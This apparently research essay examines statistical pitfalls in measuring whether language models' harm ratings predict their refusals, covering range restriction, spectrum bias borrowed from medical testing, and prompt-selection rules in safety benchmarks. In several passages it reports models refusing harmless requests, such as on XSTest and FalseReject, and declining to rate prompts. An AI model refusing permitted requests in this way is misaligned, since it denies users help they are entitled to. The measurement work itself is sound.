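On the 240 prompts, the standard deviation of the ratings within the band is 0.29 times that of the whole set. With u = 0.29, the formula gives an estimated within-band correlation of 0.35 for Model A, close to the true 0.38, but 0.43 for Model B, whose true correlation is zero. It therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order. The formula works for Model A because the relation between ratings and refusals continues through the band, which it does not for Model B. To know whether the relation continues, a researcher would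 need the borderline data that the formula was supposed to replace.

Preacher and colleagues describe this danger in general terms. They cite Sorrentino and Short's 1977 discussion of cases in which two variables are strongly related at the extremes but have no stable relation in the middle. A study that leaves out the middle can't detect this.

The same weakness is more obvious in imputation. If the model answers every harmless prompt and refuses every dangerous one, a logistic curve can fit these clear cases equally well whether it crosses 50% refusal at a rating of 4 or 6. The steeper the curve, the better the fit, so there is no best estimate of the slope. Pfaffel and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by excluding samples with fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, but their observed range also included both outcomes.

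Correcting in the other direction, from a narrow range to a wide one, can also produce large errors. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that psychologists had overestimated how well hiring tests predict job performance because they had corrected too much. The overcorrection usually came from using a value of u borrowed from other studies. In one meta-analysis of 120 European studies of ability tests, u was available for only 20, and their average of 1.61 was applied to the rest. Together with a correction for unreliable job ratings, this raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62.

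But 78% of those studies had tested current employees, whose employers had usually hired them on other grounds. Sackett and colleagues showed that hiring on some other measure typically narrows the spread of test scores by less than 10%. They recommended not correcting such studies unless a credible value of u is available. Their revision lowered the estimates for most hiring methods by 0.10 to 0.20. Other psychologists have objected that it involves too many subjective decisions.

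For refusals, the right value of u is even less clear, because prompts have no natural pool comparable to an employer's applicants. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.3 within the band could report a "corrected" value of 0.53, 0.69 or 0.84 by assuming a prompt set whose ratings are spread two, three or five times as widely. Those values would depend on the assumed prompt set as much as on the model. Researchers can avoid choosing u by reporting the uncorrected correlation with the slope and the standard deviation of the ratings.

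### Rating risk and benefit together

A model may refuse a request because it is risky, because it offers little benefit, or for both reasons. To separate these, a researcher can collect a risk rating and a benefit rating for each prompt and fit a regression with a weight for each:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × risk + b₂ × benefit

Clear cases are poor tests of whether a model considers risk alone or weighs it against benefit. Plainly dangerous prompts tend to have high risk and little legitimate benefit, and many plainly harmless ones are useful and carry no risk. Suppose that benefit is always exactly 10 minus risk across the clear cases. A model that refuses whenever risk exceeds 5 then behaves just like one that refuses whenever risk exceeds benefit. Telling them apart requires prompts on which they differ, such as one with a risk of 6 and a benefit of 8, which the first model refuses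 and the second answers.

When the two ratings are strongly but not perfectly related, the regression does produce weights, but they are imprecise. If ρ is the correlation between the ratings, the variance of each weight in an ordinary regression is larger than it would be for unrelated ratings by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The variance inflation factor measures how much the correlation between the ratings increases the variance of their estimated regression weights. It is 5.3 at a correlation of −0.9 and 1.04 at −0.2. At −0.9, the study would need about five times as many prompts to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated ratings.

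The factor compares sets with the same spread of ratings. Sets of clear cases have a wider spread, which could offset the inflation in an ordinary regression. In a logistic regression, the wider spread mostly doesn't offset it, because each prompt is weighted in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model refuses the prompt. A prompt that the model refuses 2% of the time has less than a tenth of the weight of one it refuses half the time.

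The way a researcher chooses prompts can also create a correlation between the ratings. In the simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues, test scores and school grades were unrelated among all applicants but correlated at −0.71 among those admitted, because anyone with a low score on one needed a high score on the other. This negative correlation partly obscured each measure's connection with success.

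A similar effect can occur in the borderline band with the sign reversed. If a researcher picks prompts whose risks and benefits roughly cancel, the riskier prompts will also be the more beneficial ones. Suppose each point of risk raises the log-odds of refusal by 1, each point of benefit lowers them by 1, and the two ratings have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.7. A regression on risk alone then gives a slope of only about 0.3. Harm ratings may therefore still influence refusals even if their slope seems to vanish within the band, because benefits can offset their effect. A researcher can test this explanation by adding the benefit rating to the regression.

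### The inverse relation in human judgment

People's ratings of risk and benefit are often negatively related even when the real risks and benefits aren't. *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who saw an activity or technology as more beneficial tended to see it as less risky, and that the relationship was linked to whether they felt generally favourable towards it.

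Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this explanation experimentally in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). The inverse relation grew stronger when people had to judge quickly. In a second experiment, telling people only about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power tended to change their judgments of its risks, and telling them only about its risks tended to change their judgments of its benefits.

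A language model learned from human writing, so its ratings could have the same pattern. Its two ratings would then partly reflect a single overall impression of the request, and even a well-chosen set of borderline prompts might not separate them. Asking for the ratings in different conversations keeps the model from matching one to the other, but doesn't remove an impression that the prompt produces each time. The correlation between the two ratings within the band is therefore worth reporting alongside the weights.

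### Systems that score harms and benefits separately

*SafetyAnalyst* separates the two from the start. One specialised language model produces a "harm tree" for a prompt and another produces a "benefit tree". The trees list possible effects with their likelihood, extent and immediacy. The weights that turn these into a score are readable, and developers can adjust them to match prompts already labelled safe or unsafe. On a set of public benchmarks the system had an average F1 of 0.81, against less than 0.72 for existing moderation systems. (F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the system flags.)

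Weights can be easy to read without being well determined by the data. If most of the labelled prompts are clear cases, many different weightings of harm and benefit would reproduce the labels almost equally well. The benchmark score measures how well the system sorts prompts into safe and unsafe, so it doesn't show that the data favoured one weighting over another.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a scheme for a field in which risk and benefit often rise together. A request to scan code for security holes can help either a defender or an attacker. Experts rate each request on five dimensions, ignoring what the user claims to intend:

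- Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk is the harm that could result if the user were an attacker.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often defenders make such requests.
- Technical complexity is the expertise that a correct answer would take, and it can increase both the harm and the benefit.

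Developers can base different refusal policies on the ratings. A very restrictive one allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary from the security company where most of the researchers work, acknowledges that such a policy would probably block many useful requests from defenders. Because the policy uses two cut-offs, a regression that adds up weighted ratings would describe it badly.

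Linder and colleagues refined the dimensions by looking for pairs of prompts that seemed alike but plausibly deserved different decisions. One pair is about making a program start automatically, either on a Windows computer or on a Cisco Meraki network device. Experts gave both prompts the same ratings for offensive contribution and defensive benefit, but rated the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users. Pairs like this are useful for a regression because some ratings change while others stay fixed.

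The framework doesn't measure how much weight any existing model gives to each dimension, and the ratings are partly subjective. For example, experts disagreed about how much expertise it takes to extract data from a file where Windows networks store passwords. Linder and colleagues recommend combining several experts' ratings, and suggest taking the frequency of legitimate requests from usage data instead of expert opinion. A regression would then have at least one predictor that doesn't depend on a rater's overall impression of the request.

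## Spectrum bias in medical tests and what carries over

Medical researchers have known since the 1970s that easy cases can make a test look better than it is. They call this spectrum bias, a change in a test's measured accuracy caused by the mix of easy and hard cases in the study, and they have tried to measure it across hundreds of published studies.

### Where the idea comes from

Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978, in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*. They argued that a test can look better than it is at both detecting a disease and ruling it out, unless researchers try it on a broad enough range of people with and without the disease. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Doctors were optimistic about both tests but later lost faith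 in them, and Ransohoff and Feinstein thought better studies might have prevented this.

The usual measures of a test's accuracy are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. For refusals, sensitivity corresponds to the hit rate and specificity to one minus the false-alarm rate. Severe cases are easier to detect, so they raise sensitivity. Healthy volunteers seldom have other conditions that could trigger a false alarm, so they raise specificity. A study that compares only these two groups leaves out the patients doctors are unsure about, who are the main reason for having a test. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that this often happens when researchers recruit people with and without the disease separately.

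*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. The women there are either definitely pregnant or, if they are accompanying a friend or relative, very probably not. The test would look less accurate in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

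Many diseases are a matter of degree, like diabetes, which doctors diagnose when blood sugar exceeds a threshold. A slightly inaccurate test mostly misclassifies people near the threshold, so its accuracy depends on how many such people the study includes. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In the first, the measured quantity, such as blood sugar, followed a single bell curve, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, people fell into two well-separated groups, and sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%.

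### A demonstration with Covid antibody tests

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, showed the effect on real data by removing the difficult cases. They used 856 blood samples from a population survey in one German county. A laboratory procedure measured how strongly each sample neutralised the virus, and a value of 20 or more counted as positive. The researchers compared several antibody tests with this standard, first on all the samples and then without the 241 whose values lay between 1 and 100. They chose these limits in advance and ran the comparison only once.

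| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear samples only | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, clear samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| In-house test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Sensitivity rose for every test, while specificity barely moved, probably because most people without the infection had no neutralising antibodies. The Roche nucleoprotein test moved from second in sensitivity on all the samples to first on the clear ones. Without the difficult samples, the results also came close to the accuracy that the tests' developers had reported, often using blood taken before the pandemic and samples from patients with obvious infections.

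### The diagnostic odds ratio

To compare many studies, researchers often combine sensitivity and specificity into one number, the diagnostic odds ratio. It is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive result among people without it:

DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] / [(1 − specificity) / specificity]

A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of 1. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the odds of a positive result are 9 in people with the disease and 1/9 in people without it, so the DOR is 81.

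A relative diagnostic odds ratio compares the DORs of studies with and without a certain design feature. A value of 3 means the DOR is three times as high in studies with the feature. Removing the difficult samples raised the YHLO test's DOR from about 960 to about 4,650, a relative DOR of about 4.8, based on the rounded figures in the table.

### Two large comparisons

Lijmer and colleagues published the first large comparison in 1999. They took 184 studies with 218 test evaluations from published meta-analyses and used regression to estimate how design weaknesses affected the results. Studies that recruited a diseased group and a separate control group had a diagnostic odds ratio an estimated 3.0 times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

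Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call such studies "two-gate" designs because people with and without the disease enter the study through separate gates. In 2006, Rutjes and colleagues published a second comparison, covering 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used. The most extreme two-gate design, which compares severe cases with healthy controls, had a relative DOR of 4.9.

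This larger figure is much less certain. Only five of the 487 studies used the design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, which includes no effect. The five studies came from two meta-analyses. The design greatly inflated the measured accuracy of a blood test for infection with gram-negative bacteria, but had a much smaller effect on the CAGE questionnaire, a short screen for alcohol problems. Rutjes and colleagues also widened the intervals by allowing each design feature's effect to vary between meta-analyses, which Lijmer and colleagues had not done.

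Even a relative DOR of 3 to 5 can correspond to a modest change in sensitivity and specificity. The median DOR across the meta-analyses in the 2006 comparison was 30, which a test with equal sensitivity and specificity reaches when both are about 85%. Tripling the DOR raises both to about 90%, and multiplying it by 4.9 raises them to about 92%.

Separate recruitment doesn't always inflate accuracy. According to Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias*, a reference entry on the subject, two-gate studies without the extreme groups gave estimates similar to those from ordinary patient series. Reviews of single tests also disagree:

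- *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* (2015), a review of a blood test for sepsis, found a pooled AUC of 0.90 in trials whose controls included healthy people and 0.85 in the others, but didn't test the difference for significance.
- *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) found that leaving out four studies with separate control groups made no material difference.
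- *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* (2026), a review of AI systems that detect dying bone in the hip, found the reverse of the expected pattern. The DOR was 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies whose controls had other diseases.

These reviews all compare different studies, which may also differ in equipment, patients and methods. Einhauser and colleagues used the same tests on the same blood samples and changed only which samples they counted. Their study is therefore better evidence that removing difficult cases raises measured accuracy, although it covers only one disease.

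Mixing study designs can also affect what readers conclude from a meta-analysis. *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses* (Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues, 2012) examined 95 meta-analyses covering 976 studies. The odds of reporting "good" accuracy were about three times as high for meta-analyses that mixed designs as for those that included only clinically relevant patients (odds ratio 3.07, interval 1.16 to 8.11).

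### Leaving out the clear cases

Excluding clear-cut patients has the opposite effect and understates a test's accuracy. In their 2006 comparison, Rutjes and colleagues noted that researchers sometimes do this because confirming the diagnosis is expensive or invasive. They also found a relative DOR of 0.5 (interval 0.3 to 0.9) for studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms. They tentatively suggested that doctors may not order the test for patients who almost certainly have the disease or almost certainly don't.

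A set of borderline prompts has the same limitation, because it will understate how well harm ratings predict refusals on a mix with many easy requests.

### Bias or real variation

Researchers disagree about whether "bias" is the right word. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because a test's accuracy really differs between groups of people. On this view, a study of severe cases and healthy controls gives a correct result for those groups, and the error is in applying that result to other people.

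*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that test accuracy varies even in studies that don't recruit people with and without the disease separately. Murad and colleagues excluded studies that did so, known as two-gate designs, and analysed the remaining 6,909. Where the disease was more common, sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower. They suggest that prevalence is partly a proxy for severity, because specialist clinics see more patients with the disease and sicker ones. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied the studies discussed spectrum bias or spectrum effects.

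Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect. It becomes a spectrum bias if it also changes the likelihood ratios, which show how much a test result should raise or lower the odds of disease. A doctor who relied on average figures would then misjudge the patient's risk.

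Their example is the smear test for cervical cancer. Among women attending routine screening, its sensitivity was 70% and its specificity 94%. Among women referred after an abnormal smear, the figures were 93% and 60%. A positive result therefore multiplied the odds of disease by about 12 in the first group but only about 2 in the second.

Anyone using an accuracy figure needs to know which patients it is supposed to describe. Willis (2008) points out in *Spectrum bias* that a doctor usually needs to know how a test performs in a particular subgroup, while studies tend to report a weighted average over a broad population. QUADAS-3, published in February 2026, is a tool for assessing accuracy studies. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers first define an ideal trial for their question, then assess each estimate separately for risk of bias and for whether it applies to that question.

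The same distinction applies to refusals. The pooled AUC of 0.98 in the 240-prompt example is correct for that prompt set but misleading as evidence about borderline requests.

### How the parts correspond

| Medical test | Refusal study |
|---|---|
| Test result | Harm rating |
| Disease | Refusal |
| Severe cases | Clearly dangerous prompts |
| Healthy controls | Clearly harmless prompts |
| Patients about whom doctors are unsure | Borderline prompts |

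The diagnostic odds ratio shows the same inflation as the other measures. With the cut-off at 5, it is (112/8) / (16/104) = 91 for all 240 prompts, higher than for most medical tests in the 2006 comparison. For the borderline band alone, it is 1, the value for a useless test.

The refusal rate corresponds to blood sugar in the simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues. If a researcher counts a prompt as refused when its rate exceeds 50%, a prompt with a rate of 55% is like a patient just over the threshold for diabetes. Small errors in predicting the rate matter most for such borderline prompts, and a set of clear cases contains almost none.

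The medical figures of 3.0 and 4.9 don't apply to refusal studies. They compare one kind of medical study with another, and the effect differed widely even between two medical tests. A refusal study's prompts and model determine how much clear cases inflate its score.

### Where the comparison fails

The usual medical remedy for spectrum bias is to recruit patients consecutively, in the order they arrive at a clinic with the relevant symptoms. But someone has to write or collect prompts, so the researcher has to choose what mix to aim for.

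Prompt sets also differ from two-gate studies in how their cases are selected. Researchers in a two-gate study choose people by whether they have the disease, which is the outcome the test should detect. Someone writing a set of harmful and harmless prompts chooses them by apparent harm, which is close to what the rating measures, without yet knowing which ones the model will refuse. This resembles the extreme-groups designs used in psychology. Either method of selection can raise the AUC, but which one was used matters when correcting for the increase.

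The other difference is that the same model produces both the harm rating and the refusal. Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned that a test may look better than it is unless its result and the diagnosis are established independently. Lijmer and colleagues found a relative DOR of 1.3 (interval 1.0 to 1.9) for studies in which the person interpreting the reference test already knew the result of the test under study. Background knowledge can matter too. In the smear data, specificity among the referred women rose from 60% to 77% when pathologists read the smears without the patient's history and settled their disagreements.

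Using separate conversations doesn't make the rating and the refusal independent, because the same training produced both. Suppose a programmer asks how to "kill" a frozen process, and the word leads the model both to rate the request as harmful and to refuse it. The rating then correctly predicts the refusal, even though the request is harmless.

Whether a shared mistake is a flaw depends on what the study claims. In medicine, if the test and the diagnosis are wrong in the same way, the test looks accurate even though it is wrong about the patient. A refusal study is trying to predict refusals, so a harm rating that shares a mistake with the refusal still counts as a successful prediction, though it doesn't show that the model judged the harm correctly.

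## How the rule for selecting prompts shapes the result

A researcher can select prompts by their harm rating, by whether the model refuses them, or by another property, such as a label or other people's judgments. The choice affects the AUC and sometimes the slope. Some common rules make the link between ratings and refusals look stronger than it would on an ordinary mix of requests, and others make it look weaker.

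### Selecting on the rating or on the refusal

Selecting prompts by their harm rating changes the AUC and the correlation but doesn't distort the slope, because the prompts kept at each rating are still refused at the usual rate.

Selecting on the refusal can leave both the AUC and the slope unchanged. Suppose a model refuses 5% of a large pool of prompts, and a researcher keeps every refused prompt but only a random tenth of the answered ones. The AUC stays the same because it doesn't depend on the ratio of refused to answered prompts. The slope stays the same because the odds of refusal rise by the same factor at every rating. If the researcher keeps a share s_r of the refused prompts and s_a of the answered ones, the logistic regression becomes

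log(p / (1 − p)) = a + log(s_r / s_a) + b × rating

and only the constant has changed. The correlation does change, because it depends on the share of refused prompts.

This works only if the researcher picks at random within each group, unlike the two-gate medical studies that compare severe cases with healthy volunteers.

Selecting prompts with a middling refusal rate distorts the slope. Suppose there are 27 prompts, three at each rating from 1 to 9. At each rating, one prompt's log-odds of refusal equal the rating minus 5, another's are 2 higher, and the third's are 2 lower. The table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the log-odds, and the AUC when every response counts as a separate case.

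| Prompts kept | Number | Slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Ratings from 4 to 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Refusal rates from 20% to 80% | 9 | 0.2 | 0.59 |

Both bands contain nine prompts and have a low AUC, but selecting on the refusal rate also removes most of the slope. A prompt rated 8 stays in that band only if the model refuses it unusually seldom for its rating, and a prompt rated 2 stays only if the model refuses it unusually often. A researcher who saw only the band selected on refusal rate would wrongly conclude that the ratings hardly matter.

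### Joining harmful requests to everyday ones

An easy way to build a prompt set is to combine a benchmark of harmful requests with a collection of everyday instructions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) uses harmful instructions from several benchmarks and harmless ones from the general Alpaca collection. Examples include a request for a computer virus that destroys data, from the harmful set, and a request for a Memorial Day speech, from the harmless set.

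This rule selects prompts by a third variable, their source. Source is closely tied to harm, so a set chosen this way contains few borderline prompts, and its pooled AUC is high for the same reason as in the 240-prompt example.

Some benchmarks include obvious cases on purpose. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a collection of safety tests, includes SimpleSafetyTests to cover requests that are obviously or universally harmful. Six models from different developers scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on that test, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).

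When researchers combine benchmarks, the benchmarks' sizes also determine which comparisons are most common. For its analysis of refusals, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) combined 400 harmful requests from HarmBench with the 450 prompts of XSTest, of which 250 are safe and 200 unsafe. If a model refused every unsafe prompt and answered every safe one, two thirds of the pairs of refused and answered prompts would compare a HarmBench request with a safe XSTest prompt. The other third would compare XSTest's safe prompts with the unsafe ones written to contrast with them.

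### Dropping prompts that contradict their labels

Arditi and colleagues also removed harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They wanted to find the internal signal that makes a model refuse, so they needed one set of prompts that it refused and another that it answered.

To avoid generating full responses, they looked at how the model was likely to begin its response. For each model family, they listed the tokens (words or pieces of words) that usually open a refusal. For Google's Gemma models, the only token on the list was "I", as in "I cannot". They added up the probabilities of the listed tokens and converted the sum to log-odds. They then dropped harmful prompts with log-odds below zero and harmless prompts with log-odds above zero.

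This filter keeps only prompts whose estimated refusal matches their label, so the label predicts the estimated refusal perfectly. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and 20 of 100 harmless ones. The label, used as a two-point harm rating, has an AUC of 0.80. Dropping the 40 prompts where the model's behavior contradicts the label raises the AUC to 1, although neither the model nor the labels have changed. The AUC of a harm rating that mostly reproduces the label would rise for the same reason.

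The filter was reasonable for Arditi and colleagues, who weren't measuring how well anything predicts refusals. Reusing the filtered prompts to measure that would be a serious mistake, because the filter selects prompts by whether they were refused and, unlike the random selection described earlier, treats refused prompts differently depending on their label.

A researcher can also keep only the prompts that a model refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) started with 7,664 prompts and kept those that each of six models refused, which left between 790 and 1,990 prompts per model. A researcher can't calculate an AUC from any of these sets, because each set has no answered prompts for comparison.

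### Collecting safe prompts that look dangerous

Other prompt sets make the comparison deliberately hard. Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in 2024 to test whether models refuse harmless requests because of their wording. As *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, XSTest pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill a process", with unsafe ones.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a larger successor, XSB, with 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. For some types of prompt, the researchers created the unsafe version by removing or changing whatever made the original safe.

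These sets select prompts by a third variable, their wording. If alarming words raise a model's harm ratings, some of the prompts it answers will have high ratings, which lowers the AUC. The AUC falls less if the same words also make the model refuse, as in the earlier example of the frozen process.

OR-Bench, another set from 2024, also collects harmless requests that look harmful. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models' results on OR-Bench's hard subset with their results on two sets of harmful requests. Models that did better at refusing the harmful requests tended to do worse at answering the harmless ones, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67. Strict models refuse many prompts from both kinds of set, and lenient models answer many from both. Combining such sets therefore weakens the link between a prompt's label and whether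 models refuse it, whereas combining harmful requests with everyday instructions strengthens it.

The link weakens further if researchers collect harmless prompts because a model refuses them. Suppose a model rates every harmful prompt 8 and every harmless prompt 2, and refuses all the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones. With 100 random prompts of each kind, the AUC is about 0.95. Suppose a researcher instead starts with 1,000 harmless prompts, keeps all 100 that the model refused and a random 100 that it answered, and adds the 100 harmful prompts. The AUC falls to 0.75 because half of the refused prompts now have a rating of 2.

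If the researcher selected prompts based on refusals by other models, the effect would depend on how closely those models resemble the one under test. A newer model may answer most of the prompts that older ones refused.

### Hard prompts can become clear cases

XSTest has become much easier for recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* used it to test for needless refusals, and the six models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts. This counts only refusals that the model itself wrote and that every judge recognised. The rates were 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts, and 59.7% to 98.4% on sets of harmful prompts.

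The Future of Life Institute's figures give a rough count of the XSTest prompts that models treat alike. The six models in those figures scored between 0.95 and 0.99. If each response is either right or wrong, their error rates add up to about 19%. If no two models made a mistake on the same prompt, all six handled about 80% of the set correctly, or roughly 360 of the 450 prompts. The number is higher if some of their mistakes overlap.

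HarmBench is different, because the same six models scored between 0.40 and 0.98 on it. GPT-5 responded safely to 98% of the requests and Grok-4 to 40%, so at least 58% of the prompts must have divided these two models. For GPT-5, HarmBench consists almost entirely of clear cases, while for Grok-4 it contains plenty of both outcomes. (A safe response to a HarmBench request isn't always a refusal.)

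A larger comparison shows the same split. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses of 77 models to the 400 HarmBench prompts. Nineteen of the models responded safely at least 95% of the time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* and *HarmBench* pages, which give results from 81 models, label both benchmarks as saturated. One of the 81 models got the same score on every HarmBench prompt.

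However, models rarely all get the same result on a prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues began with up to 192 models, from very small ones to the largest available, and 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks. They removed only 188 prompts because no model's response could be scored or because every model got the same result. With so many models, at least one usually differs from the rest.

A prompt can be a clear case for one model and a borderline case for another. XSTest's selection rule used to make refusals harder to predict, but its prompts are now mostly clear cases for a model that answers nearly all the safe ones and refuses nearly all the unsafe ones. Refusals by weaker models remain harder to predict. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tested a model trained to refuse with a fixed message, which refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 76% of the unsafe ones. At those rates,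 the safe or unsafe label alone predicts refusals with an AUC of about 0.85.

### Defining the band by labels or by the model's own ratings

Researchers who want to study borderline prompts directly can use the prompt author's label. Gondil assigned harm levels to prompts by hand, and RefusalBench sorts prompts into tiers by rule. Labeling takes little effort, and the borderline band contains the same prompts for every model. But other people, or the model, may not rate a prompt as borderline even if its author meant it to be.

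Selecting prompts by the model's own rating avoids this mismatch. This rule also selects only on the predictor, so the slope within the band remains a fair estimate. But each model has its own band, so a comparison of two models' within-band AUCs may involve different prompts.

Selecting a narrow band of harm ratings can also fail when the scale is coarse. If the model rates harm from 1 to 5 and the researcher keeps only the prompts rated 3, every refused prompt ties with every answered one, so the AUC is 0.5 regardless of which prompts the model refuses. The band has to cover several ratings for the AUC to measure how well harm ratings predict refusals.

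### Human ratings and PluriHarms

A band defined by human ratings doesn't depend on the model under test. *PluriHarms* is a useful example because Li and colleagues designed it around borderline prompts. They started with 5,692 prompts from AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write eleven versions of each, from completely harmless (0) to unmistakably harmful (1). An algorithm then picked 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, taking at most two versions of any original. The target was to have 64% of them at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and 1% at each end of the scale.

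All 100 US-based raters judged all 150 prompts. The rank correlation between the intended harm levels and the human ratings was 0.59, so the levels roughly tracked human judgment. A band defined by these levels would therefore include some prompts that people considered clearly harmless or clearly harmful. The correlation might have been higher if the set had contained more extreme prompts.

Selecting a band of prompts by average rating differs from selecting one by disagreement. A prompt can average 50 out of 100 because everyone rates it near 50, or because half the raters choose 0 and half choose 100. Disagreement was highest at levels 0.4 to 0.8, so selecting for disagreement would favour somewhat more harmful prompts.

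Li and colleagues also tested how well AI systems could predict the human ratings on 50 of the prompts. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, yes/no labels | 0.403 |
| Random guessing | 0.386 |
| WildGuard, probabilities | 0.364 |
| GPT-4.1, without examples | 0.263 |
| GPT-5, with examples of each person's ratings | 0.195 |

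WildGuard is a safety classifier trained to decide whether a prompt is safe. Measured by average error, its probabilities were only slightly better than random guesses, and its yes/no labels were worse. This fits the complaint by Li and colleagues that existing safety systems treat harm as yes or no. But average error measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the harm ratings, not how well they rank the prompts. A classifier that gives most prompts a probability near 0 or 1 will be far from a middling rating even if it ranks the prompts well, so the errors can't be converted into an AUC.

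Some error was also unavoidable because no single score could match all the raters when they disagreed. Even the best predictions that weren't tailored to individual raters had an average error of 0.25. Li and colleagues also did not report WildGuard's error on a comparable set of clear cases, which would show how much of its error came from the borderline prompts.

*PluriHarms* measures how well a system predicts human harm ratings, not whether a model's own harm ratings predict its refusals. The prompts would suit a test of the latter, but a researcher would first have to collect the model's ratings and refusals.

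Collecting the ratings can remove prompts. When Li and colleagues asked for harm scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 11.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4 declined 14.9%. A prompt without a rating can't count toward the AUC. If these models decline to rate the same kinds of prompt that they refuse to answer, leaving those prompts out also selects prompts partly by whether the model refuses them.

Selecting prompts from a narrow band of human ratings can also flatten the slope. People may notice something harmful in a prompt that affects the model's refusals but not its stated ratings. Across a wide range of prompts, the slope would include some of this effect because the model's ratings are correlated with the human ones. Within the narrow band, most of that contribution would disappear.

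### Disagreement between models

A researcher can also select prompts on which several models behave differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One asks for an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, without any moral lesson.

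Twelve models responded to the requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each response favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6. Zhang and colleagues kept requests for which the scores on at least one value had a standard deviation of 1.5 or more. A standard deviation that large means that at least two models' scores on that value differed by 3 points or more. After removing near-duplicates, they had 43,960 requests.

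They then checked whether the responses of five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published rules for its models. All five passed on 76% of requests in a random sample, 39% of requests that the twelve models answered very differently, and 18% of requests that the five OpenAI models answered very differently. Some of the drop is unsurprising, since very different responses are less likely to all be acceptable. The pass rate fell most when the requests were selected using only the models being tested.

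This is a reason for a refusal study to leave the model under test out of the group that selects the prompts. Otherwise, the researcher selects partly on that model's refusals. Even with the model left out, the rule acts like a weaker form of selecting on the refusal rate and can flatten the slope, because similar models tend to refuse similar prompts. The band also depends on which models are chosen. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their estimates of how well a prompt separates models apply only to the models they tested.

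### Refusal rates

Of the definitions of the band, only the one based on the model's own refusal rate guarantees that the outcomes are uncertain. It is useful for finding which kinds of request a model treats inconsistently, but it is a bad way to test whether harm ratings predict refusals, because it flattens the slope, as in the example with 27 prompts.

Chance adds to the problem when there are few responses per prompt. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, there is a 23% chance that it will answer at least once in five attempts. The prompt's measured refusal rate would then be 80% or less, and it could enter the band by luck. A researcher can detect this by collecting new responses after choosing the band, but they don't undo the selection on the refusal rate.

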